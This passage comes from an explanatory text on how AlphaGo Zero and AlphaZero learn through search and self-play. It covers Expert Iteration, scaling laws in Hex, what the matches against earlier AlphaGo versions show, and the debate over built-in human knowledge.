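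The network also learns about unlikely moves much faster from search targets than from a policy gradient. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.88, C 0.10 and B only 0.02. A policy gradient changes a move's logit in proportion to the move's current probability, so even with exact values, one step would raise B's logit by only about 0.008. A search of 1,600 simulations would give B about 94% of its visits, and a cross-entropy step of the same size would raise the logit by about 0.92. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem with policy gradients in Yavalath, a board game in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses. The program first learned to avoid making three in a row. Because a line of four contains a line of three, it also gave winning moves almost no probability, and a policy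 gradient was very slow to correct this.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the network learns the search target exactly and the program searches the same position again, with the new priors of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. All ten simulations now go to B. Over the two rounds of search, the expected value has risen from 0.08 to 0.26 to 0.4, the best possible.

In the example, A and C now have targets of zero, so further training will lower their priors until the search no longer tries them. If B's evaluation turns out to be wrong, the program may no longer be able to switch to A or C. Several settings in the 2017 training loop exist to keep the program from settling on one move too early.

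DeepMind ran three processes in parallel to generate games, train the network, and test new versions of it. In each iteration, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. The training process drew batches of 2,048 positions at random from the last 500,000 games (20 iterations) and saved a copy of the network every 1,000 batches. The testing process then played 400 games between each copy and the current best network. A copy that won more than 55% of them replaced the best network in generating games. In three days the program played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches.

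The noise in the root priors lets the search try moves that the network rates near zero. Random noise makes up a quarter of each root prior, so if a move with a prior of almost zero draws 0.4, its prior for this search becomes about 0.1, and the program will try it early. If the move does well, the search visits it more, and the network learns to give it a higher prior.

Choosing the first 30 moves in proportion to their visit counts varies the openings. Without this variety, the program would play millions of very similar games and learn little about the rest of Go. After move 30, the temperature is low so that the result reflects strong play rather than a random late blunder.

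DeepMind's first value network in 2016 failed because positions from one game are so alike that it memorised results. The large pool of recent games addresses this problem, since a batch drawn from 500,000 games contains only a handful of pairs from the same game. The pool's size is a compromise because a larger pool also holds more old targets, which came from searches with weaker networks. Seify and Buro (2020) apply the method to a single-player puzzle in *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, and expect more stored data to give a better policy but lengthen training.

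The adoption test keeps a bad network from filling the pool with bad games. Over 400 games, a copy exactly as strong as the current best passes only about once in 50 attempts. A copy with a small improvement of 20 Elo points still fails about four times out of five. Rejection loses less progress than this suggests, because training continues from the rejected copy.

The program saved computing time by resigning games that it evaluated as clearly lost, but this could have distorted the training data. If it resigned too early, the network would learn that recoverable positions are lost, and the program would resign even earlier. To prevent this, DeepMind disabled resignation in 10% of games and used those games to set the resignation threshold, so that the program would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

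### What AlphaZero changed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler loop for AlphaZero. AlphaZero drops the adoption test. Training continually updates a single network, and self-play always uses the latest version. AlphaZero also halves the search to 800 simulations per move.

Other changes removed assumptions that hold only for Go. Chess and shogi have draws, so AlphaZero's result z can also be 0, and its value estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in one direction, and AlphaZero does without the extra positions even in Go. It uses the same search settings for all three games,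 except for the root noise. DeepMind adjusted the noise to the typical number of legal moves, so it is spread over a larger share of the moves in chess, which has fewer, and concentrated on a small share in Go.

Each game still needed its own training run. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for shogi can't play Go well, so only the learning procedure is general. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours and then lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. In Go, it played 21 million training games in 34 hours and then won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

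The Go result suggests that the adoption test wasn't essential, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the test, because AlphaZero had also trained on more than four times as many games. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games through search and 64 newer ones to train the networks, which suggests that search took most of the computation.

### Where the new information comes from

No person supplies answers in this loop, and the network's evaluations start out random. The only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine who has won a finished game. This information reaches earlier positions in two ways.

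The program labels every position in a game with the game's final result, z. This gives even opening positions a training signal immediately, but the signal is weak there because the winner depends very little on the fifth move when both sides play at random. The result depends much more on positions near the end of the game, so the network can learn to evaluate those first.

The other is the search. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules instead of with the network. Suppose an untrained program has one winning move and several losing ones. The search tries them, gets +1 for the winning move and -1 for the others, and gives most of its visits to the winning move. After training on many such positions, the network evaluates them correctly, so a search that starts one move earlier can use that evaluation instead of reaching the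 end of the game. Accurate evaluations should spread backwards in this way, from the end of the game to the middle and eventually to the opening.

The only facts the search adds are some consequences of the rules, which it works out for one position at a time. The network generalises these to similar positions that the program has never searched, so the program doesn't have to start every search from nothing. Without the search, the network would learn about moves only from the results of whole games, as it did with the policy gradient in 2016.

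A program that learns from its own games could also oscillate, learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. Researchers had reported this before, but Silver and colleagues did not see it in AlphaGo Zero, whose strength rose smoothly.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers were training policies on the results of lookahead before deep learning. Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, treated policy improvement as a classification problem. Their program used rollouts to estimate the value of each possible action in a sample of states, much as Tesauro and Galperin had done in backgammon. It then trained a classifier to recognise the best actions, and this classifier became the next policy. Lagoudakis and Parr explain in a companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration Using Large-Margin Classifiers* (2003), that the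 classifier extends the improved policy from the sampled states to all the others. They tested the method on balancing a pendulum and riding a simulated bicycle.

AlphaGo Zero has the same structure, with tree search in place of the rollouts and a deep network in place of the classifier. Silver and colleagues call the 2003 method a precursor of their policy training at a temperature near zero, when the target is a single best move. They also describe a later version of that method that also learned values and achieved the best Tetris results of its time, though it still used simple rollouts and hand-designed features.

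In 2014, Guo and colleagues ran MCTS on Atari games and trained a network to predict the moves it chose. The search never used the network, so it did not get stronger as the network learned, and the network could at best match it. Even after training on 800,000 moves, the network played well below the level of the search.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed this loop independently of DeepMind and called it Expert Iteration. The network, which they call the apprentice, learns from the search, which they call the expert, and then guides the next searches. They used the method to play Hex on a 9 by 9 board. In Hex, two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

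They first tested what the apprentice should copy. One network learned to predict the move chosen by a search of 10,000 simulations, as Guo's network had, and another learned to predict the share of visits each move received. After training on 100,000 positions, the two were about equally accurate, with the wrong first choice in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. The search divides its visits between nearly equal moves, so preferring the wrong one adds little to the network's training error. A mistake adds more when one move is clearly best and gets most of the visits. Training on visit shares therefore gives more weight to the decisions that matter. Visit shares also preserve information about second-best moves, which later searches need as priors.

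After training on 300,000 more positions, this network was 120 Elo points stronger. Playing without search, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Anthony and colleagues then used it to guide the search, and the guided version won 97% of games against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. Plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

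Anthony and colleagues also compared Expert Iteration with the policy gradient method DeepMind used in 2016, running each five times from the same starting network. Expert Iteration learned faster, produced stronger policies, and varied little between runs. They attribute this stability to the search, which explores several replies to each move and so keeps the policy from adapting too closely to one opponent. Later in training, apprentices playing without search beat the experts from earlier rounds. This is the clearest sign that the loop worked, since a network with a fixed teacher has no new targets to take it past the teacher's level.

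The final Expert Iteration program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, when each ran 10,000 search iterations, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. A stronger version of MoHex existed but was not available for comparison. Expert Iteration was still improving when training stopped, after about 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero used. It had neither AlphaGo Zero's adoption test nor its root noise, but its search formula gave every move at least one visit, which served the same purpose as the noise.

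Visit shares also have a drawback. The search visits some moves only to check them, and a network that copies the visit shares learns to play those moves too. Soemers and colleagues instead trained policies on the search's value estimates. In a range of board games, these policies played at least as well without search as policies trained on visit shares, and much better in some games, while spreading their probability over fewer moves. This narrower focus helps a policy that plays without search, but a wider spread may be useful when the policy guides a search, as the imitation policy of 2016 had suggested.

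### What stops progress

Anthony and colleagues name two quantities that control how fast the loop learns. One is how much stronger the search is than the network that guides it, which sets an upper limit on the next improvement. The other is how closely the new network matches the search it copies. Learning stops if the search is no stronger than the network, or if the network doesn't improve by copying the search.

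A network may be too small to reproduce its targets, or its inputs may lack the information needed to tell moves apart. Policy iteration is guaranteed to reach the best policy if the program keeps a separate table entry for every state, but Seify and Buro note that this guarantee disappears once a learned function replaces the table. A change that improves the function's output in one position can make it worse in another, and there may be no parameters that fit every position. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was still far weaker than the full program, so it had learned only part of what its searches found.

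Errors in the value are harder to detect. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that MCTS handles them well because it averages the evaluations below a move, so individual errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search, the method of traditional chess programs, assumes best play for both sides and can carry the largest error to the root. But averaging does not remove an error that all the evaluations share. If the network overvalues a certain kind of position, every simulation that reaches one repeats the mistake, and the policy learns it from the search target. The final results of games can correct the value, but only if the opponent finds the refutation, and in self-play the opponent uses the same network and may overlook it too.

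The network also learns little about positions that its games never reach. The training loss weights each kind of position by how often self-play produces it, and a strong program avoids whole regions of the game. An opponent who steers play into such a region may find large weaknesses there. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, tested three ways to change the distribution of training positions in fourteen board games. One was to train an extra policy to steer games towards positions where the network and the search disagreed. The three methods greatly improved early training in some games but made later training worse in others, and the average gain was small.

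Finally, the search may stop improving on the network. Grill and colleagues derived the formula y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α - q(a)) for the search policy. For y to equal the network's prior P, α - q(a) must be the same for every move that still has any probability, so those moves must all have the same estimated value. This happens in perfect play, where the policy chooses only among equally good moves. It also happens when a policy has settled on a bad move and given up the alternatives, which the root noise helps to prevent. When a network agrees with its search, the loop no longer changes it, but it may still play badly.

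### How strength grows with computing power

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. A later version of MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how close the training loop brought each network to perfect play, instead of only comparing the networks with one another.

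In each training run, the program's strength rose slowly from random play, then quickly, and then levelled off. Further improvement required a larger network. Comparing the best networks for each amount of computation, Jones found that ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, until the program reached perfect play. A program with twice the training computation of its opponent therefore won about two thirds of their games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. The best networks for the 9 by 9 board matched MoHex, and the fastest came close to perfect play after just under three hours of training on a single graphics card.

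There were none of the sudden jumps in strength that one might expect if the program had to discover a few key ideas. Jones points out that the same odds arise in a very simple game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their computing power and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. He considers the match a coincidence until someone finds the pattern in other games.

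Jones also varied how much the trained programs searched during play. He found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search at the same strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. This is what one would expect if training moves the results of search into the network. Jones had thought that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he explained the difference by noting that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network for every position it might meet. But a program is trained once and searches on every move, so if it plays many games, extra training takes less total computation than extra search.

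More search in play also had diminishing returns. For a given network, strength rose along an S-shaped curve as the search grew from 1 to 512 positions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed some of these results and found that a formula fitted to the smaller searches accurately predicted strength with larger ones. All the networks in that analysis had trained with searches of 64 positions, so it measures only the effect of searching more during play, not how much a network would gain from training on stronger searches.

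*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities for AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago, both games about making lines. Strength increased with computation at nearly the same rate in both. Applied to Jones's Hex data, the same formula gives an exponent of about 1.3, which means that doubling the computation multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.5. As training continued, the ratings of networks of different sizes converged to a fixed curve that depended only on size, so beyond a certain point more self-play could not make up for a network that was too small.

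## What does the comparison between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero show?

DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with three players that had learned from human games: AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master, and a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, trained only to imitate human moves. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than all three, but the programs differed in more than their use of human games.

| Compared with | AlphaGo Zero version | Thinking time | Result | Other differences |
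|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network design, imitation only | 20 blocks, up to 3 days of training | 0.4 seconds per move | AlphaGo Zero stronger within 24 hours | Weight on predicting results, amount of data, fit of the search settings |
| AlphaGo Lee | 20 blocks, 3 days | 2 hours per player | 100–0 | Network design, inputs, rollouts, training method |
| AlphaGo Master | 40 blocks, 40 days | 2 hours per player | 89–11 | Inputs, rollouts, possibly network size and training time |

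### One network design, two kinds of training

For the first comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a 20-block network on the KGS games for three days. They then had it play with search and rated it alongside successive versions of AlphaGo Zero. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it during its first day of training.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" also reports how well the networks predicted moves and results in GoKifu, a collection of professional games. The error on results is scaled so that a network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25.

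| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error on results |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The imitation network predicted more of the professionals' moves than AlphaGo Zero but played much worse. A network loses accuracy whenever it prefers a different move from the professional's, even if its own move is better. Higher accuracy went with stronger play in DeepMind's 2016 experiments, where all the networks had learned by imitation, but accuracy is a poor way to rank networks that trained on different targets. AlphaGo Zero chose the professional's move about half the time without having seen a human game, so much of professional play can apparently be worked out from the rules.

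AlphaGo Zero was better than the imitation network at predicting who won professional games. Its 20-block network improved on the 0.25 baseline by 0.073, compared with 0.043 for the imitation network. The manuscript of the AlphaGo Zero paper states that imitation was better at predicting the outcomes of these games, but its own table contradicts this. Imitation was better at predicting moves, so "outcome" may be a slip.

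The imitation network was at a disadvantage in predicting game results because it had only about 160,000 to learn from, while AlphaGo Zero had 4.9 million. To stop it from memorising the results, Silver and colleagues gave result prediction only a hundredth of the weight of move prediction. Result prediction matters for the imitation player's strength because the player had neither the rollouts nor the value network trained on self-play that had helped AlphaGo Lee.

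So the imitation player may have lost mainly because it evaluated positions badly, and its human-like priors may have done little harm. One could test this by running a search with the imitation network's priors and AlphaGo Zero's values. The search settings may also have contributed, because DeepMind had tuned them automatically to perform best with a self-play network, and the paper mentions no separate tuning for the imitation network.

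Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "requires just a few more hours to train" than learning from human games. That is true of elapsed time but not of computation. Learning from human games needs no search during training, while the 4.9 million self-play games took more than nine years of search in total, at 0.4 seconds per move and about 150 moves per game. DeepMind finished in three days by playing over a thousand games at once. A single machine playing one game at a time at the same speed would need about three years for the first day's games alone.

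A program that combines imitation with search can also beat the players it learned from. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes CrazyAra, a program for a form of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Its network trained for a day and a half on 569,537 human games, with no self-play. With tree search, CrazyAra won four of five games against Justin Tan, the 2017 world champion. Tan's rating was more than 400 Elo points above the average in the training games, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games. Five games are too few to measure the program's strength precisely, but the result suggests that a program trained on human moves can play better than the people who made them.

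### The 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol four games to one. The games used the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Lee had trained over several months, but by DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after 36 hours.

The two programs had different networks, inputs, search procedures and training methods, so their different use of human games can't explain the score alone. DeepMind measured how much the network design contributed. AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks, each with 12 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns across the board, while AlphaGo Zero had one shared network with 20 residual blocks.

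Silver and colleagues trained four network designs, using either convolutional or residual blocks and either separate networks or one shared network to predict moves and winners. All four learned from the same 2 million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, then played using AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds per move. Switching to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and sharing one network between the two tasks added about 600 more.

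The first gain can't be credited to the shortcut connections alone, because the residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in the main part instead of 12. For the second gain, a shared network takes less computation per position, so the search can examine more positions in five seconds. Silver and colleagues think the more general representation of the board that the network gained from learning both tasks together mattered more. The shared network predicted professional moves slightly less accurately but game results with smaller errors, another case in which a network became stronger while its move accuracy fell.

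Together, the two changes to the network design added about 1,200 Elo points. If a program wins 100 games out of 100, we can be 95% confident that its true winning rate is at least 97%, which corresponds to a lead of at least about 600 points. The better network design could therefore have been enough to produce the 100–0 score.

This comparison is rough because the 1,200 points come from a different setting. The older network design learned from AlphaGo Zero's games, which were probably better than the games AlphaGo Lee had trained on. But the experiment used a fixed set of games, so it leaves out a benefit of a full training run, in which a better network also generates better games for the next round.

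### The 89–11 match against AlphaGo Master

Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master is a better test of the effect of starting from human games, because Master worked much like AlphaGo Zero apart from its handcrafted inputs and rollouts. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had played 29 million training games over 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

The result agrees well with the ratings that DeepMind had calculated from a separate tournament at five seconds per move.

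| Version | Elo rating | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 5,185 | 327 |

On the Elo scale, a program with a lead of d points has an expected winning rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

This formula gives a winning rate of 87% for a lead of 327 points, close to the 89% in the match. The manuscript has e in place of 10, which would give only 69%. But its caption equates a 200-point lead with a 75% winning rate, which matches only the version with 10.

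AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master used the same input features and rollouts, and both began by training on human games. The 1,119 Elo points between them therefore came from other changes, including the new network and the new learning algorithm. That gap is more than three quarters of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

At those ratings, AlphaGo Master would also win about 99.8% of its games against AlphaGo Lee, giving it roughly an 85% chance of winning all 100 games in a match like AlphaGo Zero's. The most famous score in the AlphaGo Zero paper, 100–0, is therefore about what one would expect from a program that started from human games.

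Starting from human games could explain at most the remaining 327 points of the gap, and the other differences between the programs may also have contributed to them. AlphaGo Master's rollouts might have improved its play, as they had in 2016, or they might have made its evaluations less accurate now that its value network was much better. The handcrafted inputs could also have either helped or hurt.

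The two programs may also have differed in network size and training time, and either difference could matter a great deal. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives neither the number of blocks in AlphaGo Master's network nor the length of its training. AlphaGo Zero took about three weeks to reach AlphaGo Master's level, so if DeepMind had stopped the run then, the match would have been roughly even. If extra training computation raised strength as fast in Go as Jones found in Hex, a program with 4.5 times as much of it as its opponent would gain 327 Elo points from that alone.

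### An earlier comparison in backgammon

Backgammon provided a similar comparison more than twenty years earlier. Gerald Tesauro's Neurogammon learned from moves that a human expert had labelled, and it used handcrafted inputs for features that backgammon players consider important. His later program TD-Gammon started from random weights and learned to predict the results of its own games.

Given only a plain description of the board, TD-Gammon learned to play about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added handcrafted inputs like Neurogammon's, it became clearly stronger and approached the level of the best human players. Self-play replaced the expert's moves, but the program still gained from human knowledge about what to look for on the board.

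In Tesauro and Galperin's rollout experiments, extra inputs also reduced the errors of a simple network trained on expert data. Their small self-taught network did even better, but it was larger than the simple one, so this comparison mixes the effects of self-play and network size, much as the match against AlphaGo Lee did.

The backgammon results give reason to doubt that AlphaGo Master's handcrafted inputs made it weaker. The inputs may have helped, in which case the other differences between it and AlphaGo Zero lowered its rating by more than 327 points. But a larger network with much more training may benefit less from such inputs than TD-Gammon did, so the backgammon results don't establish whether they helped in Go.

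### Would a human start have made AlphaGo Zero weaker?

AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can become superhuman at Go without human games. Silver and colleagues extended this result to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, starting from random parameters. The first comparison is also strong evidence that imitation alone produces a much weaker Go player. Neither result implies that training on human games before self-play produces a weaker final player than self-play from random parameters.

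In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis wrote that the technique was more powerful than earlier versions of AlphaGo because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They also credited the new algorithm, more than the other differences, with making the program powerful and efficient. The ratings are consistent with the algorithm having a large effect, though the new network design also contributed. But AlphaGo Master used the new algorithm and started from training on human games, so its gains are not evidence that human knowledge had been a constraint.

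Satinder Singh, a computer scientist outside DeepMind, drew a similar conclusion in an article published with the paper. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes him as writing that AI systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". This claim is well supported if it refers to systems that only imitate humans, but it is less clear for the earlier AlphaGo programs, which relied on both human expertise and reinforcement learning.

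AlphaZero surpassed people through reinforcement learning without prior human knowledge, but the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human games. Later accounts sometimes omit this distinction. For example, the description of Google DeepMind's podcast episode with Silver, *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), presents both systems as having surpassed people without prior human knowledge.

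Testing whether initial training on human games does lasting harm would require two groups of programs that differ only in their initial parameters. One group would start from random parameters and the other from a network trained on human games. Both would have the same network size, inputs and search settings, use no rollouts, and play the same number of self-play games. Several runs in each group would show how much the results vary by chance, and training would have to continue until both groups stopped improving.

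If the two groups reached the same level, the human games would only have saved time. DeepMind would probably have saved little, since self-play caught up with the imitation network within a day and the longest run lasted 40 days. A team with a single machine would need much longer to do that day's computation, so starting from human games could make the difference between a feasible project and an infeasible one.

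The two groups may converge because AlphaGo Zero trains only on recent games, so the earliest self-play games would soon drop out of the pool. After that, the human games could affect the program only through the parameters they had shaped and the kinds of games it played as a result. The root noise could also lead the search to try moves that people avoid, though it might still miss a move that pays off only after several further unlikely moves. For the same reason, a human start could help if it led the program to useful positions that a program starting from random play rarely reaches.

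In *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM), Silver recalls that when DeepMind reran the algorithm from new random weights, it made the same progress and corrected the same errors in roughly the same order. This gives some support to the idea that the starting point matters little, and makes it less likely that the program's success was luck. But all these runs began with random weights, and a network that already has strong preferences about moves may respond to self-play differently.

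### Other ways to start self-play

*Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) tested ways to give an AlphaZero-style program a better start without human games. Early in training, when the network's evaluations are still of little use, the experiments added rollouts and a technique called RAVE to the search. RAVE pools the results of the same move played at different points in the simulations. The network learned from these improved searches before the program switched to the usual method.

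The warm start improved playing strength in many cases, with moderate gains overall. It worked especially well in Connect Four, where taking the middle column is a good general opening plan. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* offers the hypothesis that the added techniques may recover human expert knowledge in a generic way. The gains show that starting from random play can hurt performance when training is limited. They don't show whether a program that started from random play would have caught up with far more training, or whether human games would have had the same effect as the improved searches.

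CrazyAra's developers tried something closer to AlphaGo Master's training. They took the network trained on human games and trained it further on games generated by chess engines. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* reports that the resulting program, CrazyAraFish, won three games, drew one and lost six against Stockfish 10 at long time limits. A program that started from human games could therefore still win some games against a leading engine. But its later training games came from other engines rather than from self-play, and the match did not include a version of CrazyAra that had started from random weights.

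Researchers could run a small version of the missing experiment in 9 by 9 Hex, where Jones needed only a few hours and one graphics card. They could repeat his runs but first train half of the networks to imitate weak human players or programs. They could then use MoHex as the standard of perfect play to measure whether the imitators end up any further from it, as well as whether they lose to the networks that started at random.

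## What human knowledge did AlphaGo Zero still use?

AlphaGo Zero learned without human data, which here means records of games people played. Human knowledge also includes what designers know about a problem and build into a program. A program can use human games without this built-in knowledge, or the reverse. The imitation network that DeepMind compared with AlphaGo Zero learned from human games but received only the raw board as input. The stronger version of TD-Gammon learned from its own games, using inputs that reflected an expert's understanding of backgammon.

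In their methods section, Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero uses. This list qualifies the claim of mastery "without human knowledge" in the paper's title. It covers everything one would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same general kind.

### Knowledge of Go

AlphaGo Zero has the exact rules of the game. Its search uses them to find the legal moves in a position, work out the position after each move, and score any simulation that reaches the end of a game. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.

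Choosing AlphaGo Zero's scoring rules required someone to notice that the usual rules of Go rely on human judgement. People usually stop playing once they agree on who owns which territory, but Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined if the game stops before the boundaries are settled. Programs that play at random will often stop too early. DeepMind therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training and search, and Chinese rules for matches. Tromp-Taylor scoring is a version of the rules that a program can apply to any position, and it contains no advice about strategy.

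The network's input is a stack of 19-by-19 grids that matches the shape of the board, so the network doesn't have to learn which points are next to each other. Besides the current stones, the grids show the seven previous positions and the colour of the player to move. The network needs the history because Go forbids repeating a position, and the colour because White receives komi, extra points that make up for moving second.

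DeepMind also used the symmetry of the board. It rotated and reflected positions during training, and the search picked a random orientation each time it ran the network. Apart from komi, the rules are the same for both colours, so DeepMind always encoded the board from the point of view of the player to move.

The program used no other knowledge of Go. All earlier programs had a rule against filling their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero was allowed to make these moves. It also had to learn about ladders, which AlphaGo Fan's inputs had marked in advance, and did so only late in training, although human players learn about them early.

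### Knowledge from elsewhere

The paper leaves the search method, the type of network and the search settings off its list of the human knowledge AlphaGo Zero used, because someone adapting the program to another board game could keep them. People had put years of work into them, though.

MCTS is human knowledge of how to plan, which AlphaGo Zero did not learn for itself. Researchers first introduced it for Go in 2006, but it is not knowledge of Go, since Silver and colleagues note that similar methods later worked well in areas such as video games and robotics. The residual network came from image recognition, and DeepMind chose the training settings to suit it. Switching to this network produced about half of the gain in DeepMind's comparison of network designs.

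DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked for earlier versions. DeepMind used a statistical model to predict how the settings would affect the win rate and to choose new ones to try. The program then played 50 games with each new choice against an opponent with fixed settings. Tuning the search added 94 and 103 Elo points in two rounds of design before the Lee Sedol match.

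The tuning found settings very different from those people had chosen by hand, so it did not simply encode human intuition. But it passed information from one training run to the next outside the learning loop, so the runs in the paper started with random networks in a program that had already been tuned on earlier runs. *Learning to Play* points out that AlphaZero used the same settings, so they can't have depended very closely on Go.

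As AlphaGo developed, tuning also shifted weight from rollouts to the value network. Chen and colleagues report that this eventually led DeepMind to abandon rollouts, including in AlphaGo Zero. The earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from human games, so those games had some influence on AlphaGo Zero's design, even though it never trained on them.

### Marcus's case against the blank slate

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have no built-in knowledge or representations and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting a network's parameters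 after a reward.

By this standard, AlphaGo Zero is far from a blank slate. Its designers supplied the tree search, the rules, the symmetries and the convolutional layers. They also knew Go well. Fan Hui was one of the paper's seventeen authors, and ten of them had worked on the 2016 version of AlphaGo. Marcus adds that people at DeepMind chose to leave out the symmetries for chess, where they don't hold.

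This part of his argument is hard to dispute. The network's parameters started out random, but the program around them came out of decades of research.

Marcus also argues that the built-in structure explains part of the success. He compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules or tree search and whose only game-specific inputs were the screen, the score and the joystick controls. He assumes this program would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero's structure made the difference. He suspects DeepMind had tried it and not reported the failure, but offers no evidence for this. The inference is plausible, but the two programs differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which part of the structure mattered. Marcus calls this the weaker half of his argument, and says nobody has systematically searched for the kinds of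 built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, uses the history of computer Go to argue for building less human knowledge into programs. He claims that researchers repeatedly build in their own understanding of a problem, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough, he says, comes from general methods that can use more computing power, and he names two, search and learning. In both chess and Go, he writes, researchers first tried to use human understanding to avoid search, and succeeded only after they used search on a large scale.

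Much of the apparent disagreement between Marcus and Sutton comes from how they classify tree search. Marcus considers it innate structure, so he thinks AlphaGo Zero shows the value of building things in, while Sutton considers it a general method for using computation and thinks the same program shows the value of leaving human knowledge out. They agree that DeepMind supplied the search and that it was essential.

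Marcus and Sutton are also concerned with different time spans, so both could be right about the same program at different dates. Marcus asks what makes a problem learnable with realistic amounts of data and computation. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but his claim is about what happens as computation becomes cheaper.

Marcus and Sutton disagree about what designers should build into future systems. Marcus proposes representations of objects, locations and causality, among other things. Sutton says designers should not build in ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, because the world is too complex for such simple ideas. He says programs should discover these things themselves.

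Sutton is less consistent about this than his conclusion suggests. He praises modern vision systems for using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. AlphaZero provides some evidence for each side. It beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero without using rotation and reflection symmetries, though it trained on far more games. But it kept convolution, and Marcus doubts that a version without something similar could have learned as well in a comparable time.

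### MuZero and the rules

MuZero uses a learned model in place of the rules that AlphaZero's search used to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise finished games. One part of the model turns the board into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. Another computes the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move, and a third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. DeepMind trained the model to follow real games five moves ahead and to predict the search probabilities and the final result at each step. The hidden states don't have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

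The search can consider illegal moves in positions beyond the current one, but the network soon assigns them very low probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

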